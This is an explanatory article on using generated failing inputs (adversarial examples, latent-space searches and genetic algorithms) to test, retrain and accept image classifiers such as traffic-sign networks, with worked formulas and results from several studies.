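# Generated misclassified images as a way to test, retrain and accept vision classifiers

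## Image classifiers, their failures and the parties who test them

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one category from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and engineers mostly judge them by counting how many labelled photographs they classify correctly. Software-testing researchers have added tests that use a *test generator*, a program that produces new images intended to make the classifier fail. It starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a similar one that it labels wrongly. Any image that the classifier labels wrongly is a *failing input*. Developers use failing inputs to look for weaknesses and as extra training data. A company that buys a classifier can use them to test it before putting it into service.

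Suppose a vehicle maker buys a classifier for German road signs from a supplier. A separate program finds the sign in the camera picture and cuts it out, and the classifier names it. Car companies do buy driving technology from suppliers such as Mobileye, which announced in July 2023 that its vision-only sign-detection system had received formal approval across Europe.

### From image to label

Preprocessing code crops and rescales a picture, and sometimes adjusts its contrast, before passing it to the network. This code can also cause errors, so the *classifier under test* means the network together with the code. The network receives the picture as a list of numbers, which give the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A colour picture of 48 by 48 pixels has 6,912 of these numbers. They pass through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its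 inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. A training program sets the weights by running labelled images through the network, comparing the output with the labels, and adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

The last layer outputs one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into scores. Suppose the outputs are 5 for "30 km/h", 3 for "80 km/h" and 1 for "stop", and ignore the other classes. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total:

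score of class *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The scores come to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Each lies between 0 and 1, they sum to 1, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. The inputs at which the answer changes form the *decision boundary*. The gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, here 0.75, roughly indicates how far the image is from that boundary, and many generators use it as a guide.

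A classifier whose scores must sum to 1 cannot return "none of these". *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car, returns the name of an animal and raises no error. The sign classifier would do the same with a pizza advertisement, returning the name of a sign.

### What a test set measures

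Engineers divide their labelled images into a training set, which they use to adjust the network's weights, and a test set, which they keep out of training. Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. A high accuracy therefore shows that the network has done more than memorise its training images.

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built a widely used test of this kind, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, described in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). They compiled 51,840 images of 43 kinds of sign from about ten hours of video and reserved a quarter for testing. They kept all pictures of one physical sign in the same set, because near-copies in different sets would have made the test too easy. The best entry, a committee of several networks, labelled 99.46% of the 12,630 test images correctly, compared with an average of 98.84% for human participants.

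An accuracy of 99.46% leaves about 68 errors, and more than 15% of them came from a single right-of-way sign. The committee misclassified half the pictures of that sign, the ones so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly disappeared. The overall accuracy doesn't show that errors are concentrated in this way.

Benchmark accuracy also doesn't measure how a classifier handles kinds of images that the test set lacks. Stallkamp and colleagues filmed the signs for their benchmark only in daytime. They recorded 70 kinds of sign and dropped those with too few examples, so the test excludes the rarest signs. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a collection of computer-generated sign images, covers 211 German classes. A classifier could match the record on the benchmark's 43 classes and still be unable to identify the other 168.

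Averages also hide differences between classifiers. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million sign images in 454 classes from around the world and reported accuracy separately for difficult groups. The table gives their results for three networks: ResNet50, a common baseline; MobileNetV3, a small network suited to the limited hardware in a car; and CLIP, which was pretrained on images paired with text.

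| Test images | ResNet50 | MobileNetV3 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 92.60% | 92.65% | 95.33% |
| Signs with fewer than 40 test images per class | 83.81% | 80.90% | 92.91% |
| Crops smaller than 30 × 30 pixels | 87.68% | 87.89% | 93.13% |
| Datasets and regions left out of training | 89.00% | 88.95% | 93.51% |

A vehicle maker comparing overall accuracy would call the first two networks equal, but they are almost three percentage points apart on rare signs. CLIP's accuracy drops much less on rare signs than either network's, so the drop depends on the network as well as the signs.

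Breaking the results down by group helps only with groups that somebody thought to photograph. Countless slightly different versions of each photograph are also possible, and a test set contains almost none of them.

### Failures next to correct answers

Before 2013 researchers generally assumed that a network that reads a picture correctly would also read an almost identical picture correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this assumption fails for deep networks. They chose a wrong label for an image, then used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. On AlexNet, a network for everyday photographs, the changes averaged about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, too little for a person to notice. After such changes, AlexNet labelled every picture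 in a randomly chosen set as "ostrich".

They called such images *adversarial examples*. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits another group with discovering them independently the same year. It also lists earlier known instances from 1988 and, in work on spam filters, from 2004.

Random changes rarely produce these images. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified about half of them correctly. Much smaller changes, chosen by optimisation, reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the images also caused errors in networks other than the one they were made for, at rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a much faster way to produce such images and stressed that networks misclassify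 them with high confidence, so a softmax score of 0.99 does not guarantee a correct label. Research on the problem continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines it in the kind of network most common in vision.

### The oracle problem

Anyone who generates an image to test or retrain a classifier needs to know the image's correct label. Testers call a source of correct labels an *oracle*, and the lack of one the *oracle problem*. People can label images by hand, but a generator may produce thousands, and a program that always labeled them correctly would make the classifier unnecessary.

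To label a generated image, testers usually start from a *seed*, a correctly classified image with a known label, and change it slightly. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) explains the reasoning. Let *O*(*x*) be the correct label of seed *x*, and let *x*′ be the changed image. If the change stays within a chosen limit, the tester assumes that *O*(*x*′) = *O*(*x*), and the test counts as a failure if the classifier gives *x*′ any other label. The limit may apply to pixel values or to something more elaborate, and it is hard to choose well.

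These tests assume that a small change to an image leaves its correct label unchanged, which can be false for road signs. Closing the left side of the "3" on a 30 km/h sign changes few pixels but turns the number into an 80, so "80 km/h" is then the correct label. An apparent misclassification is therefore only a *reported failure* until someone has checked the image.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) used a different oracle, borrowed from ordinary software testing. They ran the same image through several networks built for the same task and looked for disagreement. If one driving network steers left where the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. The method needs no label for the new image, but it misses errors that all the networks share. Such errors are a real possibility, since adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another.

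*DeepXplore* shifted the purpose from attack to software testing. Programmers measure how thorough a test is by the share of the code it runs. This measure is useless for neural networks, because in most of the systems Pei and colleagues examined, one random input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed *neuron coverage* instead, the share of neurons that a set of tests pushes above a threshold. Their program changed the lighting or covered part of an image, using the networks' gradients to increase both neuron coverage and disagreement between the networks. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks, taking about a second per error on a laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into a guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. Retraining on the generated images raised accuracy by up to 3%.

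### Latent spaces and generative models

Pixel changes like those from 2013 rarely happen on a road. Riccio and Tonella consider them more relevant to security, where someone deliberately tampers with the image, than to ordinary functional testing. The vehicle maker has more reason to worry about faded paint, low sun and a sign knocked sideways, each of which changes thousands of pixel values together.

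Generative models can make such changes. They produce images from vectors in a *latent space*, a compact space in which each point represents a whole image. A small change to a vector can tilt an object or alter its colour or style. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three families of generative model for this purpose.

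A *variational autoencoder* consists of an encoder network, which compresses an image into a latent vector, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the image from that vector. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images while keeping the vectors close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that nearby vectors give similar images.

A *generative adversarial network* trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random vectors into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real photographs. The generated images are often sharper than an autoencoder's, but training is less stable, and the generator may produce only a narrow range of images. A conditional version also takes a class label, such as "stop sign", as input.

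A *diffusion model* is a network trained to reverse a process that adds noise to images step by step until little else remains. Once trained, it can turn fresh noise into a new image, often guided by a written description. Maryam and colleagues found that autoencoders were sufficient for handwritten digits, while diffusion models did better on complex photographs but needed more computation.

The choice of model also affects where the seed's label comes from. An autoencoder can encode a real photograph from the test set, so the seed keeps the label a person gave that photograph. The other two families usually start from a random vector, and the label is the class the tester requested. If the tester requests a 30 km/h sign and the model draws an 80, the seed is mislabelled. The generator checks the seed against the classifier before searching, which removes some mislabelled seeds but not those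 to which the classifier gives the same wrong label.

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a latent-space generator that moves each seed towards examples of other classes. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) mix latent vectors to reach images near the decision boundary.

### Developer, supplier and buyer

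How a tester can search for misclassified images depends on what the tester has access to. The *developer* trains the classifier and has the weights, the scores and the training data. The *supplier* delivers the classifier and is often the same company as the developer, but a supplier that builds on another firm's network may know little about its training data. The *buyer*, here the vehicle maker, decides whether to deploy the classifier and often has little more than a working copy.

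A tester with *white-box access* can see the model's weights and use them to compute gradients, which show how a small change to each input value would move the scores. *DeepXplore* depends on this access. With *black-box access*, the tester can only submit images and read the outputs. NIST distinguishes systems that return scores from those that return only the top label. Scores show whether a change has brought the image closer to a wrong answer, but a label alone shows nothing until it changes. A vehicle maker testing a finished unit that displays only "30" on the dashboard sees just the label, which makes testing harder, though NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

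NIST includes training data in white-box knowledge, whereas Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, place them with documentation and source code under "outside-the-box" access. The second scheme suits purchasing better, because a supplier can hand over the weights and keep the data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors with white-box access typically do not get the training data. With the data, the vehicle maker could see directly that night-time pictures are missing. It could also look for planted images like those in *BadNets* (2017), whose traffic-sign networks passed validation despite hidden behaviour.

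Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are a poor way to find unusual failures, since testers must guess which inputs matter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum because it yields evidence about how the actual system will behave in use. The two positions are compatible. A failure that a buyer finds through black-box access is a real failure of the product, but finding none may only mean that the search was weak.

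### Three conclusions from one image

Suppose a generator starts from a correctly classified image of a 30 km/h sign and produces a darker, slightly tilted version, which the classifier labels "80 km/h". The consequences of this error depend on who is testing the classifier.

A developer evaluating *robustness* tests how well the classifier's answers hold up under changes that should not matter, such as darkening or tilting a sign. If a misclassified image of a dark, tilted sign still shows a 30, it proves that the classifier fails on at least one such image. To call dark, tilted signs a *weakness*, meaning a describable kind of image on which the classifier fails more often than usual, the developer needs more images of that kind, to compare their failure rate with the usual one.

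Another developer adds the image to the training set under the label "30 km/h" and retrains the classifier, expecting the next version to do better. A wrong label would do harm here, because training would reinforce the mistake. Realism matters less. Goodfellow and colleagues lowered a network's error on ordinary handwritten digits by training it on adversarial examples, which no camera would produce by accident. To find out whether the new version is better, the developer has to test it on images that were not used in the retraining.

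To decide whether to accept the classifier, the vehicle maker needs an *acceptance test* with criteria fixed in advance. It also needs some knowledge of the *operational distribution*, which is how often its cars will encounter each kind of image. The generator searches for errors, so the image it found doesn't show how often similar images occur on the road. The case for refusing the classifier is much stronger if dark, tilted signs reading 30 appear on every evening commute than if they almost never appear.

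## What it means for a failing input to be close to a correct one

Whether a changed image can safely keep its seed's label depends on how the tester measures closeness. Researchers compare pixels, latent vectors, the parameters of a drawing, or people's impressions of similarity, and two images that are close by one of these measures are often far apart by another.

### Four measures of closeness

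Pixel distances compare two images number by number. Write the seed as *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), with each value between 0 for black and 1 for white, and the changed image as *x*′. Two distances are common:

L∞(*x*, *x*′) = maxᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ|

L2(*x*, *x*′) = √( Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)² )

L∞ is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. L2 is straight-line distance, which combines the changes across the whole image. Some researchers also use L0, the number of pixels that differ. Many programs store pixel values from 0 to 255, so papers often give an L∞ limit as 8/255, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

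Latent distance is the distance between two images' latent vectors. Two images can be close by this measure and far apart in pixels, as when a small change to the latent vector both tilts and darkens a sign. The distance also depends on the model, since a second autoencoder trained on the same photographs would place them at different distances. A small change to the vector can also change the sign's class, because somewhere on the path from the vector of a 30 km/h sign to that of an 80 km/h sign, the number in the image changes from 30 to 80.

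A domain model describes an object with parameters that a person would recognise. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, built one for handwritten digits. Their tool, DeepJanus, traces a digit as a set of Bézier curves, which are smooth curves shaped by a few control points. It moves one point slightly and turns the curves back into a 28 by 28 pixel image. Two digits are close in this model if their control points nearly coincide, and small moves keep the strokes smooth, like those of a pen. But DeepJanus uses the model only to make changes, and measures the distance between the resulting images as the L2 distance between their pixels.

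The fourth measure is similarity as people judge it. Asking people about every generated image is slow, so researchers train networks to predict their answers. One such network, DreamSim, was tuned on a large collection of human similarity judgements. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) calls it the best of its kind but points out that adversarial examples can fool all neural measures of similarity. Images that look similar may also belong to different classes. For example, a handwritten 4 with a narrow gap at the top may look more like a 9 than like another person's 4.

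### The local robustness claim

Once testers have chosen a distance *d* and a radius *r*, they can state how the classifier should behave around a seed. Let *N*(*x*) be the label that the classifier gives to *x*. The *local robustness claim* for seed *x* is:

for every *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *r*, *N*(*x*′) = *N*(*x*)

In words, no input within radius *r* of the correctly classified image gets a different label. Mathematicians call the set of inputs within that radius a *ball*, even for L∞, where it is a cube.

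One image in the ball with a different label refutes the claim, but a search that finds none does not prove it, because the ball holds too many images to try them all. This also limits measurements of *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly throughout the ball around them. Testers estimate it by running several strong attacks and counting the images on which every attack fails. As *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains, this gives only an upper bound, since a stronger attack may succeed.

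Proving the claim requires a *verifier*, a program that analyses the network's weights mathematically. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, ran a leading verifier on small digit networks with a radius of 0.03. On a two-layer network, it proved the claim for 294 digits, found counterexamples for 695 and ran out of time on 4. On a six-layer network, it ran out of time on 125 digits.

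The claim requires the classifier's answer to stay the same, whether or not that answer is the correct label of *x*′. Muthukumar and colleagues describe this as stability rather than correctness. A counterexample is a failing input only if its correct label differs from the classifier's answer.

### Equal distances, different meanings

Two changes to an image can have almost the same L2 distance even though only one of them changes the correct label. For example, a 28 by 28 pixel image might show a handwritten 4 with an open top, drawn in white (1) on black (0). Making every black pixel 0.1 lighter and every white pixel 0.1 darker changes all 784 pixels and gives an L2 distance of √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8, but the image still shows a 4. Turning eight black pixels in the original white to close the gap at the top gives an L2 distance of √(8 × 1²), or about 2.83, and the image now shows a 9. Any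 L2 ball around the original that is large enough to include a slightly stronger version of the first change also includes the 9.

L∞ separates these two images, at 0.1 for the veil and 1 for the closed gap, but it fails in other cases. Muthukumar and colleagues applied noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation to a photograph of a rose hip. Each change had an L∞ size of 240/255, almost the full range, and the picture still showed a rose hip. A fourth change of the same L∞ size made it a picture of something else.

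They propose measuring a change by its direction as well as its size. A direction is *unsafe* if a long enough step along it changes the correct label, and they estimate these directions by drawing lines from the seed to training images of other classes. Let δ = *x*′ − *x* be the change, *u* an unsafe direction of length 1, and *g* the distance along *u* at which the correct label changes. The threat is then:

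threat(*x*, δ) = max over *u* of max(⟨δ, *u*⟩, 0) / *g*(*x*, *u*)

Here ⟨δ, *u*⟩ is how far δ moves the image in direction *u*. Suppose the only unsafe direction leads to a 9 that differs from the 4 only in those eight pixels. Closing the gap moves the image 2.83 in that direction, while the veil moves it 0.28, so closing the gap has ten times the threat of the veil. In tests on photographs, the measure separated harmless from harmful changes about as well as DreamSim. It depends on training images that reveal the unsafe directions.

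Finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. With such a distance, anyone could label every new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

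### Boundaries have to lie somewhere

Another objection to local robustness is that only a classifier that gives every image the same label could be robust everywhere. Any image can be changed into any other, such as a 4 into a 9, through a series of steps each shorter than *r*. If the classifier were robust around every image on the way, the label would never change, so a classifier that labels the 4 correctly would also label the 9 as a 4. *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) attributes this criticism to *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024), which computes a robustness bound for the network as a whole.

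The objection rules out robustness around every possible image, but testers ask for it only around their seeds. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checked whether that is possible on four image collections. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.737 apart in L∞, and researchers typically test a radius of 0.1. In CIFAR-10, which holds small photographs of ten kinds of object, the closest pair is 0.212 apart and the typical radius is 0.031. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, differently labelled images in all four collections were more than twice the usual radius apart. The balls of that radius around them therefore do not overlap, and a classifier's boundary can run through the gaps.

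Yang and colleagues also prove that a suitable classifier exists. It gives each image the label of the class with the nearest member. If classes are more than 2*r* apart, an image within *r* of a 4 is more than *r* from every 9, so the classifier still labels it a 4.

This settles the logical objection, but the gaps between the collected images contain meaningful images that nobody collected. Every MNIST test digit differs from every training digit of another class by at least 0.812 in some pixel. Yet when Tramèr and colleagues altered 50 test digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, at least 70% of their human judges agreed on a new label for 88% of the altered digits.

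Riccio and Tonella accept that there must be a boundary between inputs a network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong, and ask where it lies. DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar digits on opposite sides of it. They compared a network with 99.11% accuracy and a poorly trained one with 84.34%. People recognised the original digit in 69 of 90 misclassified images from the better network and 82 of 90 from the worse one. Their average confidence in the digits they recognised, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 0.46 for the better network and 1.52 for the worse one. The better network's boundary was closer to the digits people find hard to recognise, though most of its misclassified images were still recognisable.

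### Testing many seeds together

Downing and Bultan answer the objection by using the other seeds to guess where boundaries belong. Their *multi-robustness claim* requires the local claim to hold for every seed in a set. They regard the correct label as uncertain where the balls around two differently labelled seeds overlap. Their tool, MuL2, discards any apparent failure in such a *conflict region*.

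MuL2 needs only black-box access. For each seed, it draws a random number for every pixel from a normal distribution, which gives a vector in a random direction. It scales this vector to length *r* and adds it to the seed, so the new image lies on the surface of the L2 ball. Images far from the seed are more likely to cause errors, but in many dimensions almost all of a ball already lies near its surface. For 784 pixels and a radius of 4, about 86% of the volume is more than 3.99 from the centre, because (3.99/4)⁷⁸⁴ is about 0.14. Sampling only the surface therefore helped little. In two hours on LeNet1, a small digit network, MuL2 found 10,798 failures by sampling the surface and 10,665 by sampling the whole ball.

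Pixel limits made a much bigger difference. Most of a digit image is pure black, and a random step would make about half of those pixels darker than black. Without a correction, every digit image that MuL2 generated had pixel values outside the valid range. The tool reverses any change that would take a black pixel below black or a white one above white. If a grey pixel overshoots, MuL2 can reject the image or set the pixel to the limit. Rejection discarded 98.5% of the digit images and left 4,897 failures on LeNet1, less than half as many as adjustment did. The adjusted images no longer cover the surface evenly, and some lie inside it.

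Downing and Bultan report *fault count*, the number of generated images that the network labels differently from their seeds, and *fault coverage*, the number of different confusions among those images, such as 4 read as 9 or 9 read as 4. Ten classes allow 90 such confusions, and the 10,798 faults on LeNet1 covered 56 of them. A related network, LeNet5, produced 554 faults and 16 confusions with the same seeds, radius and running time, so Downing and Bultan judge it more robust. Each fault is still only a reported failure, because MuL2 uses the seed's label as the correct label for the generated image.

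To study conflict regions, they used larger radii, at which more balls overlap. The table shows runs of 20 minutes.

| Network | Faults before discarding | In conflict regions | Faults kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 (digits) | 15,573 | 279 (1.8%) | 15,294 |
| LeNet5 (digits) | 12,098 | 342 (2.8%) | 11,756 |
| ResNet20 (small photographs) | 5,158 | 184 (3.6%) | 4,974 |

In these runs, MuL2 checked for a conflict only after the classifier's prediction had changed. Checking every image beforehand took longer and left 13,666 faults on LeNet1.

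The method also works on larger images. Starting from 2,000 photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, MuL2 found 1,310 faults in ResNet50 in two hours, including a tractor labelled "custard apple". It also found 390 cases in which a network with 98.08% accuracy on Chinese road signs labelled a sign with an exclamation mark as a crosswalk sign.

Downing and Bultan also compared MuL2 with DeepConcolic, which Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) describe in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*. DeepConcolic counts any two close images with different labels as a failure, even if their labels should differ. MuL2 found more faults in ten hours despite searching a smaller region, but the two tools counted different things as faults.

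The conflict rule depends heavily on the choice of seeds. Suppose MuL2 closes the top of a 4 and the classifier correctly answers "9". If no seed showing a 9 lies within the radius, MuL2 counts the correct answer as a fault. The percentages in the table therefore cover only the faults that fell between differently labelled seeds, and the share of faults with doubtful labels could be much higher. The rule can also discard real failures. If the classifier answers "7" for an image between a 4 and a 9, the answer is wrong on either reading, but MuL2 drops the image.

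Afzal and colleagues avoid this second problem by allowing an image several acceptable labels. They show each seed to nine other digit networks, normally accept any label that at least three of them choose, and make the verifier look for an answer outside that set. If the set is {4, 9}, an answer of "7" still counts as a failure. In a manual check on the two-layer network, they found the classifier's answer justifiable in 79 of 695 ordinary counterexamples (about 11%), compared with 22 of 682 (about 3%) when they used sets of labels. The nine networks may share errors with the classifier under test, and the method would not count those errors as failures.

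### Keeping an answer that should have changed

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when the correct label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish this *invariance error* from the more familiar *sensitivity error*. With *O* for the oracle's label and a correctly classified seed *x*:

sensitivity error: *N*(*x*′) ≠ *N*(*x*), although *O*(*x*′) = *O*(*x*)

invariance error: *N*(*x*′) = *N*(*x*), although *O*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*)

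Once the gap has closed and the image shows a "9", a classifier that still outputs "4" makes an invariance error but satisfies the local robustness claim, while one that correctly switches to "9" violates the claim. A test that only checks for changed outputs therefore misses the error and counts the correct switch as a failure.

The radius determines which kind of error testers overlook. If it is smaller than the smallest change that alters the seed's class, they leave out many larger but harmless changes, such as a thicker veil. If they set it any larger, they require the classifier to make invariance errors, which means keeping the seed's label on images whose class has changed. The smallest class-altering change differs in size from seed to seed, and for a 4 with a narrow gap it may be very small.

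To produce invariance errors, Tramèr and colleagues took a digit, found the nearest training digit of another class, shifted and rotated it to line up with the first, and copied parts of the difference into the first. Changing only 20 pixels turned one 3 into a 5. People labelled 55 of 100 altered digits differently from the originals. On the images whose label changed, an ordinary network gave the same label as people 80% of the time, while five networks designed to resist adversarial examples did so only 27% to 58% of the time.

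Another network was proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 50 digits altered by hand within that limit, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it rests on the assumption that no change within the limit alters a digit's correct label.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained a digit network against both errors. Training on ordinary adversarial examples alone gave 88.9% accuracy on images of that kind and 57.9% on images whose true class had changed. Training on both kinds gave 79% and 71%. They tested on only 100 images of each kind, but the gain suggests the trade-off is partly caused by the training. People had to supply the labels. When the researchers retrained an ordinary network on altered digits that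 kept their old labels, its accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

Tramèr and colleagues worked mainly with digits because only digit networks were then robust at large radii. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that changes within the usual limit of 8/255 can also alter the class of a small photograph. Their most robust network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 judged that 727 of those images no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of the 727, most of the three people chose the same class as the network. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, though the exact share of such images is uncertain because the panel was small. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier evidence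 that images made to fool robust networks are more likely to fool people. Reported failures may therefore become less trustworthy as classifiers improve.

For linear classifiers, which decide by the sign of a weighted sum, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, derive exactly when a small change can fool the classifier without altering the true class. Let *w* be the classifier's weights and *w*⋆ those of the true rule. They consider changes that leave the true rule's weighted sum untouched. Such a change, with L2 size at most *r*, can flip the answer at *x* if and only if:

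*r* · ‖*w*⊥‖ ≥ |⟨*w*, *x*⟩|

Here *w*⊥ is the part of *w* at right angles to *w*⋆, and ‖*w*⊥‖ is its length. *w*⊥ represents the classifier's reliance on features that are irrelevant to the true class. If *w* points in the same direction as *w*⋆, this part is zero and no such change can flip the classifier's answer unless the classifier was already undecided. A large enough change in the direction of *w*⋆ will still flip the answer, but it also changes the true class.

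## How generators search for failing inputs

Most test generators use the classifier's output on one image to choose the next, and so find failures that random changes would rarely produce. MuL2 instead draws a random direction, tests the resulting image, and draws another regardless of the classifier's output. The choice of generator depends on how much of the classifier the tester can access. Some generators need its gradients, others its scores, and a few only its labels.

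### Changing pixels

DeepXplore (2017) compares several networks on the same image. It uses gradients to change the pixels in ways that increase a weighted sum of disagreement and neuron coverage, until one network gives a different answer from the rest. The tester needs white-box access and more than one network for the same task.

DLFuzz (2018) adds noise to a seed image and needs no second network or human label for comparison, according to *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025). *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2025) reports that DLFuzz prioritizes images that raise neuron coverage, so it also needs white-box access.

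In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) doubted that such failures help developers much. They argued that it is unclear how to fix these failures and that the same pixel changes are unlikely to occur in practice. They wanted to search only among images that could plausibly belong to the task.

### Searching among plausible images

The tool SINVAD searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder. In its simplest form, the program starts from a random latent vector and adds a random number to the first element. It decodes the vector into an image and computes a *fitness*, a number that measures how far the image is from the tester's goal. If the fitness falls, the program keeps the change. It then moves on to the next element.

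To test the idea, Kang and colleagues ran this search once on the pixels of a 28 by 28 image and once on an autoencoder's latent vector of 400 numbers. Both searches aimed for an image with a chosen *surprise adequacy*, which measures how unusual a network's neuron activations are compared with those from training. In the example they show, both reached a similar fitness, but the pixel search produced something like television static, while the latent search produced a recognisable digit.

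A surprise measure requires white-box access because it uses neuron activations. SINVAD can also use a fitness function based on softmax scores, which a tester can compute with black-box access.

Dunn and colleagues used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network for everyday photographs, and changed the activations inside it as well as its input vector. They changed activations only in the first six of its 18 layers, because early layers mostly control large features, such as an object's shape and position. The program backpropagates from the classifier's scores through the classifier and into BigGAN, adjusts the activations slightly and generates the image again. It repeats this until a chosen wrong class leads every other class by a set margin. The changes start at zero and grow slowly, so they are usually still small when the search stops.

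This method needs the classifier's weights. Dunn and colleagues planted faults in classifiers, such as telling castles from palaces by whether the sky was cloudy. They then used the method to find these faults, and reported that existing methods missed them.

### A genetic search, step by step

Maryam and colleagues built a search that needs only the classifier's scores and works with all three families of generative model. It is a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a population of candidates, discards the worst and combines the rest. Its fitness is the gap between the score of the expected class and the highest score of any other class:

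fitness(*x*) = σ_expected(*x*) − max σᵢ(*x*), over all classes *i* other than the expected one

Suppose the seed image shows a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier scores "30 km/h" at 0.62 and "80 km/h" at 0.25. The fitness is 0.62 − 0.25 = 0.37. If a mutated version scores 0.44 for "30 km/h" and 0.47 for "80 km/h", its fitness is −0.03. A negative value means a wrong class now scores higher than the correct one, so the program reports a failure. If Dunn and colleagues had set a margin of 0.1, they would have continued this search, because "80 km/h" leads by only 0.03.

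The search runs as follows, with the settings from the experiments:

1. Draw an image from the seed vector and run the classifier on it. If the classifier gives the wrong label, discard the seed.
2. Make 25 copies of the seed vector and add random noise to each. These form the first population.
3. Turn the 25 vectors into images, run the classifier on them and compute the fitness of each.
4. Keep the ten vectors with the lowest fitness. If the lowest value is below zero, return that image and stop.
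5. If the lowest value is the same as in the previous round, double the strength of the noise. Otherwise, reset the noise to its starting strength.
6. Make 15 new vectors. For each, pick two of the ten survivors at random, cut both at the same random point, and join the first part of one to the second part of the other. Add noise to the result. If any number falls outside the range observed in the generative model's training, move it back to the limit.
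7. Return to step 3 with the ten survivors and the 15 new vectors. Give up after 250 rounds.

In step 4, a version of the sign with scores of 0.55 and 0.31 has a fitness of 0.24 and would probably survive. One with scores of 0.70 and 0.15 has a fitness of 0.55, which is worse than the seed's, so it would probably be discarded.

The noise in steps 2 and 6 follows the formula

*z*′ = *z* + δ · ε

where *z* is the latent vector, ε is a vector of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and δ is the *perturbation step*, which sets the strength of the noise. The ten survivors pass unchanged into the next round, so the best fitness normally cannot get worse. An unchanged value therefore means that none of the new vectors beat the old best, and a larger step gives the search a chance to leave that region. The version of SINVAD that Weissl and colleagues tested does the opposite, reducing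 the size of its mutations when progress stalls.

A dashboard unit that displays only "30" would defeat this search, because step 4 needs scores to rank the images.

Maryam and colleagues ran the search with two starting values of δ. To set them, they measured the range of values in 1,000 latent vectors and divided it by 10,000 for the small step and by 1,000 for the large one. The table shows results for a small digit network with 99.46% accuracy and for VGG19, a classifier of everyday photographs, on pictures of teddy bears.

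| Images | Generative model | Usable seeds out of 100 | Failures, small step | Failures, large step | Mean rounds, small step | Mean rounds, large step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Autoencoder | 99 | 4 | 99 | 245 | 63 |
| Digits | Adversarial network | 99 | 8 | 96 | 242 | 107 |
| Digits | Diffusion model | 87 | 44 | 87 | 165 | 27 |
| Teddy bears | Autoencoder | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 1.4 |
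| Teddy bears | Adversarial network | 85 | 85 | 85 | 98 | 26 |
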